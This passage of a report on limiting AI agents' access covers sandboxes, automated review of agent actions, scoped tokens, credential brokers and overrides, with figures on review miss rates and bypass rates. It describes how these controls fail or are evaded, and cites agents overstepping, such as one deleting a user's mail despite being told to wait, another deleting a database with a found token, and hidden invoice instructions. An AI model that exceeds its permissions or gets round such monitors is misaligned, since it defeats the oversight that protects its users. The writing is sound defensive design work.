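A sandbox replaces many small decisions with a single one about where the agent can work. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes the version built into Claude Code, which uses the operating system to set two boundaries. Commands can read and change files in the current project folder but can't change files elsewhere. Their network traffic has to go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that connects only to approved sites and asks the user about new ones. The same limits apply to any program a command starts, so the agent can't use a Python script to get around them, even though it can use one to get around prompts when an allow rule covers Python.

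Suppose a programmer asks the agent to fix a bug. The agent edits the code and runs the tests inside the sandbox without asking for permission. If a test tries to download data from an unfamiliar site, the proxy holds the connection and prompts the programmer for approval.

Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use, which would turn 50 prompts into 8. Judging by Yan's small comparison of 10 prompts with 18, people may not read those 8 any more carefully, but the sandbox still limits the damage if they read carelessly.

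A sandbox needs maintenance, since each new tool or site may need a new setting. Incident reports suggest that users turn off a sandbox that keeps blocking legitimate work, so a company should test its staff's most common tasks in the sandbox before requiring it. A sandbox may also protect less than users expect. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but the agent's own file tools and connectors still run directly on the computer. Putting the whole agent in a container or virtual machine restricts those too. Anthropic also documents a setting that controls whether commands that fail in the sandbox can run outside it. Allowing this keeps tasks from getting stuck but gives the agent a regular way out of the sandbox.

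Only the credential can limit what an agent does in the accounts clerk's mailbox, because the messages are on the mail server and a sandbox on the clerk's computer wouldn't cover them.

### How automated review handles an action

Automated review handles actions that would otherwise require asking the user for approval. According to Anthropic, Claude Code first checks whether an action is harmless by nature, such as searching files, or matches a narrow allow rule, and if so runs it immediately. It also runs edits inside the project folder immediately, because programmers can inspect and undo them later. It sends shell commands, web requests and actions in outside services to a second model for review.

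That model first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement and tends to block. If it would block the action, it reasons through the case and decides again. In Anthropic's test, the quick judgement alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. The second judgement cut that to 0.4% but let through a few additional dangerous actions. The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve something. It also doesn't see the files and web pages the agent has read, because they might contain instructions planted by an attacker.

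After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the agent is running unattended, the session ends instead.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a similar system for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It reviews only the actions that need to leave the sandbox. They illustrate it with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use:

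| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Left the sandbox after automated review approved them | 713 |
| Blocked, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Blocked, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

By OpenAI's count, 720 of these actions would have interrupted someone under manual approval, but only 3 did under automated review. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under manual approval. That figure measures time and covers all users, so it isn't comparable with OpenAI's.

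A reviewer that approved everything would cause no interruptions, so these figures are weak evidence of safety without a miss rate. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, write attacks designed to defeat Anthropic's review. After Anthropic strengthened the review, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% doesn't predict the miss rate in ordinary work.

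An earlier test used 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the review missed 17% of them, or about nine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's review caught 90.3% of invented cases of overeager behaviour, but they warn that testers found ways to mislead it and that it doesn't cover what an agent does inside the sandbox.

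Automated review leaves the agent's reach unchanged. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for Codex users, calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant".

### Over-broad allow rules

Claude Code suspends the broadest allow rules during automated review, which closes the Python loophole without bringing back the prompts that led people to write those rules. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, still apply. But commands that used to run immediately now have to wait for a check, which may block them by mistake.

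Trębacz and colleagues found the same problem at OpenAI, where a "sizable minority" of internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file let the agent start another copy of Codex with its protections turned off.

OpenAI argues that restrictions frustrate users, who then switch to full access, write permissive rules or approve commands they don't understand. This is very close to the claim that strict controls lead users to hand over broad credentials. OpenAI could observe its own staff, but it didn't publish how often they used full access before and after it introduced automated review. It reports that most of its internal use of the Codex desktop app, measured by the amount of text the models process, now runs under automated review. Any users who switched from full access gained a check, but for those who switched from manual approval, the gain depends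 on how carefully they had been reading the approval prompts.

### Approving a plan and enforcing it

Users could also approve a plan for the whole job. Most people can judge whether they want a job done a certain way better than they can judge whether a shell command is safe. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" for agents as one way to reduce consent fatigue.

Approving a plan does little if the agent can depart from it. Summer Yue told her agent to wait before acting, and it deleted her mail anyway. Software should limit the agent's permissions to what the approved plan requires. If a clerk approves a plan to read one mailbox, check purchase orders and fill in a spreadsheet, the agent should receive permission to do only those things. MiniScope, a research system, calculates the smallest set of permissions that a task needs.

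In 2026, Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions, including MiniScope. They looked for three qualities: little effort for the user, rules with a precise formal meaning, and enforcement by ordinary code that gives the same result every time. Twelve proposals required little effort. Five of those also had predictable enforcement and two others had formal rules, but none had all three qualities. The researchers think a system with all three is achievable because existing proposals already combine them in pairs.

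Only six of the proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. The commercial agents were better at this, with exceptions. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, the researchers couldn't find a way to withdraw an old session's folder access within the app. Codex had a clear switch for automated review, but it applied to every tool in the session, and a clerk might want automated review for a spreadsheet but personal approval for email. The survey describes what these systems offer and doesn't measure whether people keep using them.

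Plans take time to read, and they can't cover everything an agent will need, such as a contract in another folder that an invoice refers to. A strict plan therefore needs a quick way to add access. An "ask me first" rule for every unexpected action would mostly recreate the permission prompts, and people in Yan's experiment approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that such rules referred to them.

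### An identity for the agent

NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and linking them to the person or system that runs it, to keep the agent's actions distinct from its user's. A log could then record that an invoice agent opened a message on a clerk's behalf.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other security agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, gives similar advice. It recommends that each agent have its own cryptographic keys, have only the permissions its approved tasks require, and be unable to change those permissions. It also advises companies to keep a register of their agents, compare it regularly with the agents that are running, and refuse access to any that aren't listed.

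In one of the guide's examples, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts "to reduce friction". An attacker who breaks into a minor tool connected to the agent can then change contracts and approve payments. To avoid delays more safely, the company needed a quick way to give the agent narrow access.

Separate identities mean more accounts to create, watch and delete. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task. A new identity for every task makes the logs easier to follow, but a busy company might need thousands a day. The concept paper received over 600 formal responses, and NIST's demonstration project was still at the planning stage, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference session notice.

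### Making narrow access quick

Tools can already tell an agent exactly which permission it lacks. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out how this works for connections over the web:

1. The agent's software asks a tool for something without a token.
2. The tool refuses and should name the scopes that the request needs.
3. The software opens a browser page where the user approves those scopes.
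4. The software receives a token that works only for that tool.
5. If a later request needs more access, the tool refuses again and names what is missing, and the software asks the user for it.

The refusal in the last step includes the detail missing from the vague error messages in Shen and colleagues' tests, so whoever handles it has less reason to approve everything. The specification also recommends that tools list all the missing scopes at once, because requesting them one at a time would interrupt the user repeatedly.

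Access can still grow too broad. Under the specification, when the agent's software requests a new scope, it should also request the earlier ones again so that it doesn't lose them. By the end of a long session, the token may cover everything the agent has needed. If a tool doesn't specify the scopes for a request, the software requests every scope on the tool's published list. That list is supposed to be minimal, but the tool's developer decides what goes on it. Authorisation is also optional in the protocol. Tools that communicate with the agent on the same computer are supposed to take credentials from its environment. That often means the kind of settings from which a coding assistant leaked live passwords in the incident described earlier.

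Each employee normally has to approve each tool separately. In June 2026, the Model Context Protocol project declared an alternative ready for general use, in which an administrator approves a tool once in the system that handles staff logins. When an employee logs in, that system gives the agent's software a signed statement of who the employee is, and the software exchanges it for a token. The employee never sees an approval page. Okta was the first login provider to support this, and Anthropic's Claude products and tools from companies such as Asana and Figma support it too.

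The announcement argues that separate approvals push people towards "brittle workarounds", but gives no count of them. The new method would remove most of the clerk's wait once an administrator had approved the mail tool. It also stops people from connecting a personal account to a work tool by mistake. But access follows the employee's groups and roles, which may allow much more than the task requires. A clerk whose role covers every shared mailbox could get an agent with access to all of them, so the company still has to define a narrower scope for the task.

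### Credentials that expire and secrets the agent never sees

Short-lived credentials limit the harm from forgotten keys. If the token that PocketOS's agent found had expired after its original job, the agent couldn't have used it to delete the database.

Automatic renewal can undo this benefit. Software often renews a one-hour token with a second credential, called a refresh token, which lasts longer and needs at least as much protection. If nobody sets an end date for renewals, the access is effectively permanent. A company should set one limit for the token and another for the whole task. If the task limit is too short, long jobs will fail partway through and staff will look for a key that doesn't expire.

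Expiry doesn't help if a thief uses a stolen token immediately. NIST points to tokens that work only for a program that can prove it holds a matching secret key, so a thief can't use a copied token without the key. A company can use these tokens only with services that support them.

A credential broker goes further by keeping the real secret away from the agent. The online version of Claude Code uses one for GitHub, a service that stores code. According to Anthropic, the agent works in a sandbox with a limited credential that only the broker accepts. When the agent tries to upload code, the broker checks the credential and the request, including whether the code is going to the right branch. It then adds the real GitHub token and sends the request on. An agent that searched its sandbox for keys wouldn't find that token.

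A broker could also help where a service offers only broad access. If a supplier's website accepts only a username and password, the broker could log in itself and allow the agent only to download invoices, without waiting for the supplier to offer narrower access.

The broker takes work to build and maintain because it has to parse each service's requests in enough detail to check them. It also holds many secrets in one place, so a break-in would be serious, and a breakdown could stop every agent at once. The agent can still misuse whatever the broker allows.

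### Emergency overrides

Some needs are too urgent for the normal process. Suppose an agent preparing the payroll can't open a corrected file, the person who controls the file is away, and the bank's deadline is in an hour. An emergency override would let a payroll manager give the agent access to that file immediately. The software would record who did it and why, tell the file's owner, end the access after an hour and flag the case for review the next day. The manager has to start the override, because an agent that could start its own could bypass its limits.

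Overrides become routine when nobody fixes the gap that caused them. If the payroll agent still can't open corrected files next month, the manager will use the override again, and colleagues will learn that using it is faster than requesting access. The log then becomes too long for anyone to review closely, as it did in the Norwegian hospitals.

If each review takes five minutes, reviewing 20 overrides a week takes less than two hours, while reviewing 2,000 would take more than four full-time employees. To keep the number down, a company can treat a repeat override for the same reason as a request to change the normal permission. It can also limit how many overrides each person can use, as the universities did with temporary login codes. The limit will sometimes block a person with a real emergency, so someone on call should be able to raise it.

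### The clerk's request, from start to expiry

With these parts, the accounts clerk's three-week wait could shrink to a few minutes. The company in this example is invented.

Before any clerk asks, the security team defines a task called "match invoices". It lets an agent read the accounts mailbox and the purchase orders, and write to one spreadsheet. The agent can't send mail, delete messages or make payments. The connector's own permission would cover every shared mailbox the clerk can open, so the company routes requests to the connector through a broker that passes on only those for the accounts mailbox. This preparation may well take three weeks, but the company does it once for all its clerks.

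On Monday morning, the clerk chooses the task and sets it to end on Friday, when the month's accounts close. The software confirms that the clerk can already open the mailbox, the orders and the spreadsheet. Because the agent will get less access than the clerk has, no manager needs to approve the request. The agent receives its own identity, linked to the clerk's, and a token that the software renews every hour until Friday. The broker keeps the credential for the mail system.

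The agent matches most of the invoices without a prompt. When it finds one that refers to a contract in another folder, the document system refuses access and reports which permission is missing. The clerk sees a single prompt showing the contract's name and the invoice, and can allow the agent to read that contract for an hour. If the clerk can't open the folder either, the request goes to the person who controls it, and the agent continues with other invoices.

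Suppose a clerk's agent reads an invoice with hidden instructions to email the supplier list to an outside address. Even if the agent tries to follow them, it can't send the email because it has no permission to send mail. The clerk doesn't have to notice the instructions, which matters because many volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment approved requests of this sort.

At the end of Friday, the software stops renewing the token and disables the agent's identity. The log records what the agent read and on whose behalf. If the accounts close late, the clerk can extend the task once, until Monday. Next month, the clerk starts the same task again.

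The agent can still match an invoice to the wrong order, so the clerk has to check the spreadsheet before anyone pays. The clerk could also paste a password into another agent, but the best excuse for that is gone because the official way now takes about as long. Most people in Okta's survey who used unapproved tools found it easier to use their own account, so many of them might not use an official process that took even half a day.

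### Finding out whether people stay

A company can check whether the design works by measuring results before and after each change. It should measure waiting time from when someone needs access until the agent can do the job, and include people who gave up or never asked. The slowest requests matter more than the average, because someone who waits four months is more likely to borrow a login than someone who waits a day.

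The bypass share is the proportion of sessions that run without checks. It should exclude sessions in a properly isolated sandbox, where bypass mode may be reasonable, and include sessions with allow rules so broad that they have the same effect as bypass mode. The company should count people as well as sessions, since a few heavy users can account for most of the total.

Personal keys and shared passwords are harder to count. Signs of them include logins to the mail system from unknown software, traffic to AI services under keys the company didn't issue, and expense claims for personal AI subscriptions. Such monitoring can also lead people to bypass controls. Some of the remote workers interviewed by Alromaih and colleagues did so because they disliked being watched.

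Trębacz and colleagues list what OpenAI monitors in its automated review, including how often actions go to review, how much delay this adds, how often users overrule a decision and which commands the review repeatedly flags. These figures can show that a control is annoying users before they leave, but they don't cover users who have already left.

A count of blocked actions can include many false alarms. At Gusto, about 10% of session transcripts included a block, which Anthropic and Vorwerck both present as evidence that automated review was useful. But if the review mistakenly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block. All of Gusto's blocks could in principle have been false alarms, and someone has to check a sample of them to find out.

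The company can also ask staff about workarounds. In Kirlappos and colleagues' interviews, employees described theirs without being pressed, so people may be willing to talk if they don't expect punishment. The company could promise not to discipline anyone who reports a shared login or personal key, and treat the report as a request for access. The promise shouldn't cover deliberate theft or sabotage. To avoid seeming to approve the workaround, the company can set a date for replacing the credential and then cancel the old one.

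### What bypassing does to a control

Approval and review stop fewer dangerous commands when more sessions bypass them. As noted earlier, about 25% of Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, and in Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands while automated review stopped 89%. If dangerous commands are spread evenly across sessions and nothing stops those in bypass mode, manual approval would stop 0.75 × 13.6%, or about 10%, of all dangerous commands. Automated review would stop 0.75 × 89%, or about 67%.

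| Assumption | Stopped by manual approval | Stopped by automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses bypass mode | 13.6% | 89% |
| 25% of sessions bypass checks, with danger spread evenly | 10% | 67% |
| 25% of sessions bypass checks and contain half the danger | 7% | 44% |

This is an illustration, not an estimate for any company. The 25% comes from customers, and the other two figures come from paid testers in an artificial environment. Manual approval might do worse than the table suggests, because allow rules let some commands run without a prompt. The 25% was also measured when manual approval was the default, so fewer people might bypass automated review.

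The calculation still supports introducing automated review before banning bypass mode. If a company relies on manual approval and bans bypass mode, the share of dangerous commands it stops rises by only about 3 percentage points, even if everyone obeys. If it introduces automated review first, the same ban adds about 22 points. Users are also likely to resist the ban less then, since they won't have to answer constant prompts.

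### When to close the other routes

The same order makes sense for shared passwords and personal keys. If the company blocks them before the clerk has a working connector, the clerk still has to finish the invoices and may find a workaround that is harder to detect. Once the clerk can get access through the connector in minutes, blocking them takes away little that the clerk needs. A company should test the new route with the people who used the old one, and close the old one when most of their tasks work. The remaining cases can use the override, since waiting until every task works could leave the old route open forever.

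If an attacker may already have a credential, the company should cancel it immediately, even if this interrupts someone's work, and then help that person get access another way.

Hard limits also suit actions that agents seldom need and that could do great or permanent harm, such as deleting backups, paying a new bank account, turning off logs or sending secrets outside the company. Anthropic says that automated review in Claude Code is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave automated review or run the command personally, and companies can add their own prohibitions. Nuro's engineers block commands that delete whole folders, and a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set his agent's review not to approve messages to other people.

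Limits like these should drive few people away, because they rarely interfere with a job. In the break-even rule, they reduce the loss inside the control and barely change the share of work outside it. A ban on reading email, however, would interfere with the clerk's job, because the invoices arrive by email.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. That is a sensible starting point for a power station or a defence contractor, which can control its computers and keep doing the work by hand. An ordinary company whose clerks already give agents their logins would have to check whether the rule stopped the practice or only led clerks to hide it.

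Where a hard limit is right, the company should build it into the credential or the service, because an agent can ignore an instruction. A token that doesn't permit payments will stop the clerk's agent from paying a fraudulent invoice, even if the agent, the reviewing model and the clerk all miss the fraud.
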